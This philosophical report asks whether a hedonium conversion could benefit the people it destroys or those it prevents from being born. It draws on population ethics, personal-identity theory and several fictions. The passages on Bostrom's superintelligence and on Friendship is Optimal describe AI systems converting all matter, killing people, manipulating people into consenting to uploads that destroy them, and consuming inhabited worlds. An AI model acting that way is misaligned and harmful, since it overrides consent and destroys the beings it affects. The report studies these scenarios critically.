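# Whether a Future of Optimised Experience Can Be Good for the People Destroyed to Make It, or for Those Never Born Because of It

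## The question and the terms it needs

Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasurable experience as possible. It does not exist, and nobody knows how to make it. The word comes from speculation about the far future, where writers use it to work out what would follow if pleasure were the only thing worth having. In this report, "conversion" means a process in which some agent turns all the matter within its reach, including living bodies, into minds with the best experiences matter can support. Measured by pleasure alone, the result would be better than any future in which people go on roughly as they are. On the face of it, though, it would contain nobody now alive and none of the children they would have had.

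Whether the converted future would be good for someone may depend on which of three groups they belong to. Existing people are those alive when conversion comes. Never-born people are those who would have been born later had the existing people lived, but who never exist because of conversion. The new minds are whatever has the optimised experiences afterwards. The converted future could be wonderful because of the new minds alone, which would leave open whether it is good for anyone else.

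### Hedonium and the shockwave

*Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (Carl Shulman, 2012) introduced the word "hedonium". Utilitarians who add up pleasure and subtract pain want to know what the balance will be over the long run. Shulman pointed out that living things produce both at a very low density, since life on Earth uses a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy and nervous systems use only part of that. Software built for the purpose could produce both at a far higher density. Shulman used "computronium" to mean mature computing hardware, and called it hedonium when optimised for the most pleasure per unit of energy and "dolorium" when optimised for the most pain. His default guess was that hedonium would produce as much pleasure per joule as dolorium would produce pain. He argued that if civilisations colonised the galaxy and used a nontrivial share of their resources for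 either, all the human and animal life on Earth would be negligible in the total.

A broader word, "utilitronium", sometimes means the same thing as hedonium. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* notes that it can also mean whatever arrangement has the most value on a given view, such as satisfied preferences if those are what counts. The Alignment Forum's *Utilitronium* defines the word even more broadly, so that for an imagined machine that values only paperclips, utilitronium is paperclips.

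In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that an artificial intelligence with pleasure as its final goal might run digital minds in states of euphoria, without any faculty that pleasure does not require. These minds could lack memory, sensory perception and language, and consist of little more than reward circuitry. Many might share most of their underlying machinery. The label "the new minds" is therefore imprecise, since it is unclear how many there would be or how far each would count as a someone. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum, describe hedonium as a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness. They note that people disagree about whether a universe full of it would be good or would prove that happiness is not all that matters.

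The hedonium shockwave is the spread of this material outward through space, presumably at close to the speed of light, turning everything it reaches into more of itself. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) says that a classical utilitarian with mature technology might have a duty to launch self-replicating probes across the galaxy, then the local cluster of galaxies, then the supercluster, until the expansion of the universe put the rest out of reach.

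### Good for someone, and good

A person's well-being is what is good for her, or how well her life goes for her. This is only one kind of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. An outcome is impersonally good if it makes the world better, whether or not it is better for any individual. *Population axiology*, Hilary Greaves's survey of theories about how to rank outcomes with different populations, likewise separates "better overall" from "better for" a given person.

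In 1903 the philosopher G.E. Moore argued that the notion of "good for" someone has no distinct meaning. When a man calls pleasure good for him, Moore thought, he can mean only that the pleasure is good, or that his getting it is good. If so, the only question about conversion is whether the converted world is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Moore assumed what he had to prove, that plain "good" is the only notion we need. That reply seems right, because a person can agree that the world would be better without her and still see, without confusion, that she would be the one to lose by it. The dispute continues, though, and Thomas Hurka revived Moore's challenge in 2021.

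In the same book, Bostrom describes a case where the two kinds of good differ. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, quotes the scenario, in which a superintelligence sets out to do whatever is morally right and finds that this means producing the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. It converts the accessible universe for that purpose, and everyone probably dies, because simulating existing human brains is an inefficient way to produce pleasure. Bostrom would rather keep a preserve, say the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could flourish, and leave the other hundred billion galaxies to the superintelligence, which would sacrifice only a tiny fraction of the total pleasure.

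Häggström shares the preference but doubts that it is consistent with giving morality great weight. The other galaxies turn out the same either way, so the choice affects only the Milky Way, where the preserve might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings when there could have been 10⁴⁵ happier ones. Anyone who measures by impersonal good alone will find this objection hard to answer. The preserve's appeal comes instead from the thought that it would be better *for us*.

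### Two meanings of "benefit"

A comparative benefit leaves someone better off than she would have been under some alternative. An absolute benefit is good for her in itself, whatever the alternative was. The two mostly go together for people who exist either way, but not when the act that confers the benefit also creates the person who gets it.

McMahan (2012), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, gives the standard argument that nobody is better off for having come into existence. If existing were better for a person than never existing, then never existing would be worse for her. But nothing can be worse for someone who never exists, since there is no such person to suffer the misfortune. McMahan holds that coming into existence can still be *good* for a person if the good things in her life more than make up for the bad.

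He illustrates this with three options: causing a particular person to exist and live to 80, causing the same person to exist and live to 60, or causing nobody to exist. If the life is worth living, either of the first two benefits him in the absolute sense, which McMahan calls "noncomparative". Living to 80 is also better for him than living to 60, but neither is better for him than never existing. Holtug (2001) disputes the last claim in *On the value of coming into existence*, which defends comparativism, the view that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing.

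On McMahan's account, a blissful new mind gets an absolute benefit from conversion but no comparative one. But an existing person has a life that would otherwise continue, so conversion can be compared with that continued life.

### What makes a life go well

So far "well-being" has been a blank to fill in, and philosophers usually fill it in one of three ways.

Hedonism about well-being is the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly for the one who lives it. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, a pleasure's value depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. Hedonium is designed to score as high as possible on this measure.

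On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are actually fulfilled. Someone who wants to write a great novel does not get what she wants by hallucinating that she has written one.

Objective list theorists hold that several things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Pleasure can be on the list too. The minds Bostrom describes, with no memory or language, would struggle to gain knowledge or friendship, so a list theorist should rate their lives much lower than a hedonist does. A list theorist could optimise for something richer, but the result would probably not be uniform, because complex values, as the Alignment Forum defines them, are not best served by any single homogeneous arrangement of matter.

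### Adding up, or asking who gains

Total utilitarianism is the view that one should bring about the greatest sum of well-being, whoever has it. Greaves states the part of it that ranks outcomes, which she calls Totalism: one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being. The value of an outcome X is

V(X) = (number of people in X) × (their average well-being).

The sum needs a zero point, usually the level at which a life becomes worth living. The formula does not depend on who the people are, so V would stay the same if strangers at the same levels replaced the whole population.

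Some people see this as a kind of perfect impartiality and the theory's great merit, while others think it gets the point of morality backwards. *Person-affecting utilitarianism* charges that impersonal versions of the theory treat persons as mere containers for good. The philosopher Jan Narveson wanted a different form of principle. Derek Parfit contrasts the impersonal form, which might run "We ought to increase happiness", with Narveson's, which would concern affecting people for the better. Narveson's best-known line, which Greaves quotes, is "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

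The person-affecting restriction turns that attitude into a test. In slogan form, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, spells it out in two clauses:

- If outcome A is better than B, then A is better than B for at least one individual.
- If A is better than B for someone and worse for no one, then A is better than B.

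The first clause is the restriction proper. Arrhenius adds the second because both friends and critics of the idea seem to accept it.

*The Value of Existence* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2015) stresses that how much the restriction rules out depends on whether existence can be better for a person than non-existence. Suppose that it cannot. Now compare two futures with equally many people, none of whom appears in both. The lives are all excellent in one future and all hellish in the other, and people alive today fare the same either way. The excellent future is then better for nobody, so by the first clause it cannot be better. Arrhenius calls this clearly the wrong answer, and it is hard to disagree. Yet anyone who accepts the restriction and thinks, as McMahan does, that nobody gains by coming into existence must accept that answer. McMahan himself does not have to, because he thinks absolute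 benefits also give moral reasons.

### Anna, Beth and the new mind

In an example with invented numbers, Anna is alive and has 50 units of good life ahead of her. If she lives, she will have a daughter, Beth, whose whole life will contain 80. Conversion would end Anna's life now, prevent Beth's, and create one new mind with 1,000. Anna's past is the same in both outcomes, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Using these numbers assumes that one scale can measure all three lives, which a list theorist in particular might question.

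| | No conversion | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, from now on | 50 | 0 |
| Beth | 80 | never exists |
| New mind | never exists | 1,000 |
| **Total** | **130** | **1,000** |

Two of the cells contain "never exists" instead of a zero, because a zero would suggest that non-existence is a level of well-being that a person can be above or below. Much of the disagreement between comparativists and their opponents is about whether it is.

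A total utilitarian would prefer the right-hand column because 1,000 is more than 130, and would still prefer it if the new mind had only 131. But the bottom row does not show for whom the right-hand column is better. Taken at face value, the table shows that Anna loses 50 and nobody compensates her.

The restriction's implications depend on whether existing can be better for someone than never existing. If it cannot, conversion is worse for Anna and better for nobody, so by the second clause the world without conversion is better. If it can, as comparativism holds, conversion is better for the new mind, worse for Anna, and probably worse for Beth. The first clause then does not rule out that conversion is better, but neither clause implies that it is.

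Anyone who claims that conversion is good for the people it removes has to change an entry in the table or read it differently. They could claim, for example, that Anna survives as the new mind, so the 1,000 belongs in her row. People who imagine turning *themselves* into hedonium may have something like this in mind. Shulman mentions agents who might do it out of personal hedonism, which would make little sense if they expected simply to die. Whether Anna would survive depends on what it takes for a person to continue existing through so drastic a change.

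Alternatively, Anna does die, but something that happens afterwards is good for her, perhaps because it fulfils a wish she had. Her 0 would then be too low. If the later event is worth 10 to her, it is good for her in the absolute sense, but she is still 40 units worse off than if conversion had never happened. Conversion as a whole would be better for her only if the event were worth more than 50.

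In Beth's case, the claim would have to be that never existing is better for her than the life she would have had. This claim requires comparativism, or something close to it, and a reason to think that a life marked 80 is worse than it looks.

The remaining option is to keep the table unchanged and say that someone else benefits. The new mind has a superb life, which may make the world better and may even justify what happened, but Anna still loses her 50.

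## The hedonium shockwave story and three other fictions of conversion

"What I did in the Hedonium Shockwave, by Emma, age six and a half" is a short story that the writer Ozy posted on LessWrong. Emma, the narrator, believes that everyone is about to be happy forever. She reports what the adults around her say and do without understanding most of it, so readers have to work out what is coming. Readers disagreed in the comments about what that was, and whether conversion is good for Emma depends on who was right.

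### What Emma expects

In the hedonium shockwave story, Betelgeuse and Alpha Centauri have gone dark, and scientists have concluded that the stars were turning into happiness. The wave will reach Earth in ten days. Emma explains that it will make everyone happy, by which she means people, animals, flowers, the ground and her cat, River. She no longer plans to be a scientist, because she is going to be happy forever instead.

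Ordinary life has mostly stopped. The shops are empty, the family eats out of tins, and Emma's school has replaced maths with stories, films and hours of recess. Her father, a police officer, still goes to work, though her mother asks him why he bothers arresting people who may never get a trial. He has thrown out the calendars because her mother cried whenever she looked at them.

Emma plans to have sweets for dinner every day and a mermaid toy whose legs really turn into a tail. She will travel the world as a princess who collects Pokémon, and River will still be her favourite because Emma knew her before. When she tells her mother about the sweets and the mermaid, her mother presses her forehead against Emma's for a long time and says nothing. Emma tries to cheer her up with the part about the princess, but her mother makes the face she makes when the dog dies in a film, and Emma guesses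 that grown-ups don't like being Pokémon trainers.

Before the wave arrives, Emma's father buys her a whole shelf of sweets, and she no longer has to do phonics. These are small but real gains for her, and they come from the news of conversion, not from conversion itself. The same news ruins her parents' last weeks. In the example of Anna, her past was the same whether or not conversion happened, so it could be left out of the comparison, but the past of a family that sees the wave coming has to be included because the news changes it.

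### What readers thought would happen to her

Some readers took Emma more or less at her word and assumed that the wave would make people blissful and that those people would live on. One thought the sad thing in the story was how upset the parents were, since Emma might be wrong about *why* she would be happy but would have no complaints once it happened. If these readers are right, conversion is probably very good for Emma, because she exchanges an ordinary life for an endless and far more pleasant one. That would be enough for a hedonist about well-being, but a desire theorist would still ask whether Emma gets the mermaid and the cat or merely stops wanting them.

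Another commenter replied that the wave would tear everyone's bodies apart for building material. The atoms might go into countless tiny computers repeating some basic circuit for bliss, or into a sort of "maximum-happiness algae". More optimistically, they might all become part of one enormous, complicated experience, as if a "very happy god" had eaten the world. Some of these outcomes may make the future much better than others, but in all of them Emma's memories and identity would be gone. She would die at six and a half, which is as bad for her as any other death at that age, and the bliss would belong to the new minds.

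After this reply, the reader who had found only the parents sad now found the wave "much more bittersweet". The reader still welcomed it, because there was so much intense suffering on Earth that hedonium would be worth having even if the reader did not survive to enjoy it. The reader had first thought the wave was good for the people it reached, but now thought it was good mainly because of what replaced them. The appeal to suffering keeps some of the original thought, since a quick death can be better for someone whose remaining life would contain only pain. Emma is not in that position, and nor is anyone else in the story as far as Ozy shows.

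A third reader objected to the commenter's description of the tiny computers as "representing" bliss. Writing "I love school" a hundred times on a blackboard does not make anyone love school. If the circuits only encode a description of bliss and nothing feels it, then Emma dies and nobody is better off.

Several people accepted that Emma's self would disappear but denied that this was much of a loss. One pointed out that Buddhists, among others, treat the dissolution of personal narrative as the highest good. Another replied that nonattachment usually means relief from the mental causes of pain, whereas hedonium means the greatest possible pleasure, engineered not to fade. The comparison also fails for a simpler reason, which is that a monk who loses his sense of self is still there to enjoy the peace, whereas Emma would not survive being used as material for the wave.

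One commenter had assumed a much kinder wave, which takes each person apart atom by atom, measures everything, and reassembles them in a simulated world where more of their wishes can come true. The commenter argued this partly because all the children expect paradise, and adults in a collapsing society seemed unlikely to be able to coordinate to keep the truth from them. The commenter also thought any civilisation moral enough to want to rescue the universe from lifelessness would announce its plans and listen to pleas from the few places that already had life. Whether this would be good for Emma depends on whether the reassembled girl is Emma, who would then get the bliss and perhaps the mermaid, or a new girl with Emma's memories.

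The same discussion produced the word "person-affecting-preference-satisfaction-onium" for what Emma is really imagining, matter arranged to give particular, already existing people what they want. One reader suspected that this would soon turn into ordinary hedonium. A person whose every wish came true at once might keep wishing for better experiences until she reached the best one possible. That could happen to some people, but it is hard to see how it would happen to someone whose wishes are about a particular cat.

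The bleakest interpretation came from a reader who didn't know the term and assumed that the parents had made up the happy part, and that the real threat was an asteroid or perhaps "grey goo", an imagined swarm of self-copying machines that consumes everything. Avery Lea Smith mentioned a related theory, which she credited to a user called Raemon, that the wave was some aliens' version of paperclips, an arbitrary goal. Smith pointed out that Ozy barely depicts life after the shockwave. She wrote that one could hope the aliens had designed it with Fun Theory in mind (a series of LessWrong essays about what would make a very long future worth living), but the tone of the story made her doubt it. If the aliens had no such concern, Emma dies and the wave may not create even happy algae.

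### Checking these readings against the story

It is fairly clear that both parents expect Emma to die. Her father gives the most direct evidence. He lets her have the sweets because, he tells her, "You're Not Going To Live Long Enough To Get Diabetes", and he says that the criminals he arrests can spend their "last weeks" in jail. Her mother's dog-in-a-film face suggests that she expects it too.

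It does not follow that she will. Her parents know only what the scientists have told them, and the scientists have only watched from light years away as some stars went out. The wave travels at nearly the speed of light, so it arrives soon after the light that reveals it, and the scientists can't have had much time to study it. Nobody has returned from a converted star. Even if the adults are right that the wave will take their bodies, they could be wrong about what happens next.

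The weakest idea is that the parents are covering for an ordinary disaster. Emma says that grown-ups say "hedonium shockwave" to *each other*, at home and on television, until they all start crying, which they wouldn't need to do for the children's benefit. An asteroid also would not put out Betelgeuse. Grey goo might, so a modified version remains possible, in which the wave is real but "happiness" is a mistake or a comforting word for it. This version is hard to refute because Emma's account of the research ("a lot of very hard science") doesn't include anything about how anyone detected happiness in a star. The reader who came to find the wave bittersweet argued similarly that, given how little anyone understands about consciousness, nobody could know that the wave was hedonium, and it might even be a substance that suffers.

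Emma lists the ground alongside the people and says that all of it will turn into happiness. Soil has no life to improve, so the only way to make it happy is to build something out of it that can feel. If the same process applies to everything on Emma's list, then people are also just raw material. Nothing she reports suggests that the wave keeps the people and rebuilds only the ground, though a six-year-old could have missed that distinction.

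Advocates of a shockwave sometimes make this distinction themselves. *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that utilitarianism ultimately implies starting one, and defines it as the conversion of as much of the universe's "unthinking matter" as possible. By that definition Emma and River are exempt. But the next sentence of the post describes self-replicating probes that spread at close to the speed of light and convert all the matter they touch. Even if the probes could recognise a child and go around her, she would die soon after they converted the ground and the air. To leave existing people alive, a shockwave would have to spare whole planets, and probably their suns.

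Emma's argument with Liam, a boy at school, suggests the opposite. Liam says that there won't be any icky girls after the shockwave, because nobody could be happy forever with girls around. Emma replies that the girls are going to turn into happiness too, and that maybe the wave will make Liam the sort of person who would be happy even if girls were there. This is a sophisticated thought, and it fits best with the view that people survive with different wants. But she says it during a playground quarrel, and moments later she tells him that maybe there won't be any boys, and hits him in the head.

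She also never applies the idea to herself. In her own version of the future she still likes pink and still can't stand Liam. If the wave can make Liam happy around girls, it can presumably make Emma happy without River, and then the happiness she gets has little to do with the happiness she is looking forward to. She tells a story about a Christmas when she begged for a talking doll and got one that could say only three things, none of them related to what she said to it. Ozy may have meant this as a warning about the wave, which would fit the minds without language that Bostrom imagined, though this is only a hint.

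Nobody in the story mentions scanning, records, or a message from whoever sent the wave. The story doesn't rule these out, but the argument from secrecy is weak because the adults barely hide what is happening. They cry in front of the children, and Emma's father tells her that she won't live long, though she doesn't take it in.

The reading that people are raw material therefore has the most support. The adults clearly believe it, and it explains why the list includes the ground. If this reading is right, conversion is bad for Emma, however blissful the result. But Ozy never settles whether the wave preserves anything of the people it reaches, whether what it makes can feel, or whether it makes one mind or trillions.

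### Altered people: "Three Worlds Collide"

Emma's proposal for Liam is the central event of "Three Worlds Collide", a 2009 novella by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. A human starship meets two alien species. The crew call one of them the Babyeaters, because the adults eat all but about one in a hundred of their children. The children can talk, and they scream as they are eaten. The adults love them but regard the practice as the foundation of all morality, and their word for "good" literally means eating children. One crew member insists almost at once that they have to save the children, whatever the adults believe.

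The other species, the Super Happy People, live in almost constant pleasure and are far more advanced than humanity. They see humans much as the humans see the Babyeaters, and are especially appalled that human parents let their children feel pain. Their solution is a compromise that changes all three species. Humans will lose physical pain, embarrassment and romantic misery. The Babyeaters will eat only young that are not yet conscious, and the other two species will adopt a version of the custom.

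Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, the Super Happy People carry out the plan. In the other, the crew blow up the star of a human colony to cut the route to the rest of humanity, killing most of the colony's billions of people.

Nobody in this story has to die for the sake of the new minds, because the existing people become them. They keep their memories and relationships and wake up in a world without pain. If hedonism about well-being is true, the change is obviously good for them. Desire theories give a less certain answer, because the change removes the desires that oppose it. The humans on the ship do not want to become people who eat babies, but afterwards they would not mind. It is hard to say whether their earlier or later desires should decide the matter. Their being glad afterwards doesn't settle it, since the same would be true of any change thorough enough to make people glad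 of it.

Readers have disagreed about the offer. One LessWrong commenter would have accepted it, after trying to argue the Super Happy People out of the baby-eating. For the people in the colony, the offer does look better than the alternative, in which they lose everything so that others can stay as they are. If the shockwave did to Emma what the Super Happy People want to do to humanity, there would be a fairly strong case that it was good for her, and her parents would have much less reason to cry.

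### Re-created people: "True Names"

Cory Doctorow and Benjamin Rosenbaum's novella "True Names" (2008) comes closer to the shockwave. Three collective intelligences appear to be competing to turn all matter into themselves. Demiurge, which thinks of itself as a steward, converts one per cent of the matter it reaches and uses that to watch over and protect the rest. Beebe, where most of the story takes place, is a noisy society of software minds that split off from Demiurge long ago and has forgotten that it did. Brobdignag is a cloud of tiny engines that copy themselves flawlessly and devour everything in their way. Demiurge describes it as simple, uniform and "asentient", meaning that it has no experiences, and believes some lost civilisation made it as a weapon or a game.

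Near the end, Brobdignag itself explains that it is made of the engines but is distinct from them. Minds arise in the patterns the engines form as they move, much as a flock arises from birds. These minds wonder what the universe was like before. They collect traces of earlier intelligences, reconstruct their thoughts, and have begun to run some of those intelligences again. Paquette, a member of Beebe who has been trying to find out who is emulating her, turns out to be one of them.

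This is a reason to doubt that the wave in Emma's story leaves nothing behind. Demiurge had studied Brobdignag for a long time and was still wrong about whether it contained anyone. A converted star might also look dead from Earth but be full of minds, some of which might resemble the people who used to live there.

That alone does not make the outcome good for the people who used to live there. Brobdignag's reconstructions start from leftover signals, which may not preserve enough of a person to bring her back. It re-creates its predecessors because some of its minds are curious or grateful, but others would rather forget about old models and get on with the party, so Emma would depend on the new minds taking an interest in her. Even if they rebuilt her, this would benefit the Emma who died only if the two were the same person. The people of Beebe are used to existing in several instances,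 so that question may trouble them less than it would trouble Emma's mother.

A few of the minds in Brobdignag want to leave islands of space unconverted as nature reserves, though none of them knows how. Bostrom wanted a similar preserve for humans, but here the idea comes from minds made of converted matter. Brobdignag also differs from hedonium in that its makers weren't trying to produce pleasure, and its minds arose by accident, with their own tastes and disagreements. Someone who finds Brobdignag more cheerful than "maximum-happiness algae" is probably responding to those disagreements.

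### Uploaded people and everyone else: "Friendship is Optimal"

In "Friendship is Optimal" (2012), a novella by the pseudonymous author Iceman, a games studio builds an artificial intelligence to run an online game based on *My Little Pony*, and gives it the goal of satisfying human values through friendship and ponies. The AI takes the form of the show's Princess Celestia. It soon concludes that it can satisfy people much better if they live inside the game, and it offers to upload them. The procedure scans the brain and destroys it. The AI may not upload anybody without their consent, but it is extremely good at getting people to agree.

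Those who go become ponies. The AI builds a world around what each of them values, rather than simply flooding them with pleasure. Someone who enjoys hard problems gets hard problems, along with friends who are glad to discuss them. A desire theorist would consider this much closer to good for them than hedonium. They also have friendship and achievement of a kind, so even an objective list theorist might be fairly satisfied, apart from wondering whether friends made to order count. Both judgements assume that the pony is the same person who sat down in the scanner.

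The AI eventually uses up the Earth and spreads outward in search of more matter. It finds planets that give off complicated radio signals, presumably the work of intelligent life. It checks them for humans, finds none, and turns them into more computing material for the ponies. Its programmers told it to satisfy human values, and the inhabitants do not meet its definition of human.

The same process is arguably wonderful for the people it uploads and fatal for those aliens, and which outcome someone gets depends on a line in a definition. Emma would do well here if she could accept ponies instead of Pokémon, but River would not, because a cat is not human. The AI would notice that Emma missed River and supply a convincing cat, but it would do this for Emma's sake. As long as Emma was satisfied, it would have no reason to care whether the cat was River.

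### How much a story can settle

One commenter denied that the sadness of Emma's parents counts against the wave, saying that the story shows only an awkward stage in the transition, in which human survival instincts react badly to something that is better overall. This doesn't adequately explain the parents' sadness. In the scene with the mermaid toy, Emma's mother cries because she thinks her daughter is looking forward to a life she will not have, not because she fears for herself. Her grief is reasonable if she is right about that and mistaken if the wave will leave Emma alive and blissful, but the grief itself is not evidence for either possibility.

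Ozy also stops with ten days still to go, so readers see the dread and none of the bliss. A scene set afterwards would be hard for any author to write, because it would need a narrator, and choosing Emma would assume that she survives. The wave kills people, replaces them, and does so without asking, and a reader who hates the ending may be reacting to any of these. Other readers were unmoved. Both before and after reading, one commenter thought a universe of optimised experience clearly better than one full of particular people with wonderful lives, and was equally sure that nobody should convert existing people by force.

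A story is much better at exposing an ambiguity, and this one does so in a single sentence. When Emma says that everyone is going to be happy forever, she means her parents, River and, reluctantly, Liam. An adult could truthfully say the same words about whatever exists after those people are gone. The promise sounds like a benefit to Emma only because "everyone" still seems to include her. Shulman's figures for pleasure per joule would not help her notice that the word's meaning had changed.

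Authors can also stipulate facts that would be impossible to discover. Yudkowsky can declare that his humans keep their memories, and Iceman can declare that the scan is accurate. But they can't settle questions of identity this way. When Iceman writes that a character wakes up as a pony, the sentence uses one name for both the pony and the human being in the chair, and the reader goes along with it. A sceptic about uploading could accept every other detail in the book and still think that the human being is dead and the pony is somebody else.

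## A copied, rebuilt or merged mind: when the destroyed person would still be there

If Anna would *be* the new mind, she would get its 1,000 units of good life instead of her own 50, and conversion would be among the best things that could happen to her. But if the new mind would only contain her atoms, its happiness might benefit her no more than a stranger's would.

Knowing how closely a new mind resembles Anna isn't enough to tell whether she is still there. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit points out that two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls. Philosophers call this likeness qualitative identity, and they call being one and the same thing numerical identity. If someone paints one of the balls red, it no longer looks the same, but it is still that ball. Similarly, Anna could change a great deal and go on living, and a machine could make someone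 exactly like her after she was dead.

### The same atoms

A conversion that used Anna's body as material might keep every atom in it, but keeping the same atoms can't be necessary for her survival. The philosopher Eric Olson (2015), in *Life After Death and the Devastation of the Grave*, compares a person to a slow-motion fountain, always taking in new atoms and expelling old ones. Anna has survived the past year, though very few of the atoms in her today were there when it began.

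Rebuilding a person from their original atoms might still be enough to bring them back. Philosophers of religion have debated this because some Christians believe that God will raise the dead by gathering their atoms and putting them back in place. Peter van Inwagen (1978), a Christian who thinks resurrection is possible, argues in *The possibility of resurrection* that this method would not bring anyone back. He imagines monks who claim to own a manuscript in Augustine's own hand. They admit that Arians burned it in 457, but say that God re-created it in 458. Van Inwagen replies that even God could only have made a perfect copy, because the ink on the new pages was put there by God and not by Augustine. He also argues that if a father accidentally knocks over his daughter's house of blocks and rebuilds it with every block in its old position, the new house is his work and not hers.

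The atoms in Anna's body are where they are because of the internal processes that make up her life. If a fire ends those processes and God later returns the atoms to their places, they are there because of God. Van Inwagen's other argument doesn't depend on the comparisons with manuscripts and toy blocks. Perhaps none of the atoms in him now were in him when he was ten. God could then collect the atoms that made up the boy of 1952 and reassemble them while the adult was still alive. If reassembly were enough for survival, the man and the boy could each truthfully tell the other "you are me", even though there would be two of them.

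Van Inwagen himself suggested that God might secretly take each person's corpse, or perhaps only the brain, at the moment of death and leave a counterfeit to rot. In 1978 he thought this was the only way resurrection could happen. In a 1997 postscript he allowed that an omnipotent being might have methods he could not conceive of, though he still expected God to preserve some remnant of each person.

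Some people think a thing may be able to return after it has stopped existing. Merricks suggests in *The Resurrection of the Body* that a watch might do this. If taking the watch apart ends its existence, and putting the parts back together restores it, then it has "jumped" a gap in time. Olson answers that a watch in pieces still has most of its structure, and a watchmaker could tell what sort of watch it was. If someone melted the parts down, few people would think that anyone could restore the same watch from the atoms. Olson thinks a person's atoms are more like the grains in a sandcastle than like a watch's gears.

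Even if van Inwagen is wrong, that doesn't help Anna much, because conversion would arrange her atoms in whatever pattern produces the most pleasure, rather than put them back where they were. Nobody in the debate about resurrection thinks that reusing someone's atoms in a quite different pattern would bring that person back.

### Parfit's teletransporter

Anna's mind is a better candidate for what has to survive. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a person at one time to a person at another. These chains don't obviously need the same atoms, or even the same body.

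Parfit, in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, imagines a machine that would keep the chains of psychological connection but destroy the body. He presses a green button on Earth. A scanner destroys his body while recording the state of every cell, then sends the information by radio to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica out of new matter. The man who wakes up on Mars remembers pressing the button and has the same cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some people think this is just a fast way to travel. Others think Parfit dies on Earth and the man on Mars is somebody else who believes he is Parfit.

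In the second half of the story, he presses the button and nothing seems to happen. An attendant explains that a new scanner records people without destroying them, but it damages their hearts, so the Parfit on Earth has only a few days to live. His replica on Mars tries to console him over a screen, promising to look after his children and finish his book. Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case. Here it seems clear that the replica is another person, because if Parfit pinches himself on Earth, the replica feels nothing.

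Parfit thinks that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, even if the replica is not the same person. He rejects the conclusion most people would draw, that the man on Earth is facing something almost as bad as ordinary death.

He reaches this conclusion partly by asking what a person is. If each of us had an indivisible soul, there would always be a fact about where it went. Parfit thinks we could have had such souls, but that the evidence is against it. Without souls, he argues, a person's existence just consists in the existence of a body and a series of connected thoughts and experiences. He calls this view Reductionism and illustrates it with some trees on a hill. Someone who already knows about the trees and then learns that they form a copse has learned something about the word "copse" but nothing more about the hill.

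Parfit then imagines a range of operations that replace some proportion of his cells with exact duplicates, from none to all. If none are replaced, the person who wakes up is Parfit, and if all are, the case is the same as that of the man on Mars, whom many people consider a mere replica. If they are right, and if there must always be a yes-or-no answer to whether the person who wakes up is Parfit, then somewhere in the range replacing a few more cells makes the difference between his surviving and his dying. Nobody could find that borderline, because every patient would wake up convinced that he was Parfit. Parfit concludes that in some of these cases the question "would it be me?" has no answer, and that we could know everything that happened without one.

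That makes identity less definite than it seemed, but it doesn't yet show that people can stop caring about it. Parfit argues for that by imagining that a person is divided. People have survived the removal of a whole brain hemisphere. Suppose that either half of Anna's brain could carry on her mental life, and that surgeons move one half into a new body and destroy the other. She would presumably survive. Now suppose that they successfully move both halves into two different bodies. The two people who wake up can't both be Anna, since they are not each other, and on Parfit's view, as the New Statesman summarises it, choosing one of them would be arbitrary. So Anna seems to have ceased to exist. Yet each of the two has everything that the single survivor had in the first operation. It would be strange to regard a double success as a death, so Parfit concludes that Anna only ever had reason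 to want psychological continuity with someone in the future, whether or not that person would be her.

People who reject Parfit's conclusion still have to explain what happens when a person divides. Zimmerman (1999), in *The Compatibility of Materialism and Survival*, argues that van Inwagen's kind of materialism implies that whether a person survives sometimes depends on what happens elsewhere. For example, whether Anna wakes up in the bed on the left could depend on whether a surgeon drops the other half of her brain. Zimmerman finds this hard to believe, but Parfit can accept it as a fact about identity because he doesn't think identity matters much.

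If the new mind had Anna's memories, plans and character, then on Parfit's view she could look forward to its 1,000 units about as reasonably as she looks forward to her own old age. Calling this *good for Anna* is a further step. If the replica isn't her, she is dead and someone else has the bliss. Parfit claims that she has no good reason to mind, which is close to calling the outcome a benefit to her. But people who think Anna can benefit only from what she herself receives can reasonably decline to call it that.

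The Branch-Line Case is also a bigger problem for Parfit than he suggests. His character admits that the replica's promises console him only a little. Parfit could attribute the remaining dread to a lingering belief in something like a soul, but the man on Earth might reply that he is about to have a heart attack that his replica on Mars won't feel.

### A person as a living organism

Perhaps the replica isn't Anna because Anna is an animal. Philosophers call this view animalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, animalists deny that we are, among other things, souls, bundles of mental states, or brains or parts of brains. A human animal exists before it has any memories and can outlive all of them, so psychological continuity is neither necessary nor sufficient for its survival. The view's best-known defender is Olson, and van Inwagen holds something similar. In van Inwagen's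 version, as Zimmerman explains it, an organism lasts exactly as long as its life does, and a life is a process in which matter keeps itself organised in roughly the same way.

Olson's main argument against the teletransporter uses the *Star Trek* version, where the Captain beams up to his ship. If the machine scans him without harming him, he obviously stays on the planet and the man on the ship is a copy. Anyone who thinks the machine moves the Captain has to say that the man left on the planet is new. But nobody can make a new man in one place just by arranging atoms in another. Olson says it would be like creating a house of yellow bricks in Kansas by arranging red bricks in Japan.

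His second argument uses the Colossus of Rhodes, the ancient statue that fell in an earthquake. Suppose builders promise to make a replica in Las Vegas and to restore the original in Rhodes. They would do exactly the same thing in both places, so nothing could make one statue the original and the other a copy. Likewise, there would be no difference between bringing Anna back and making a new person just like her.

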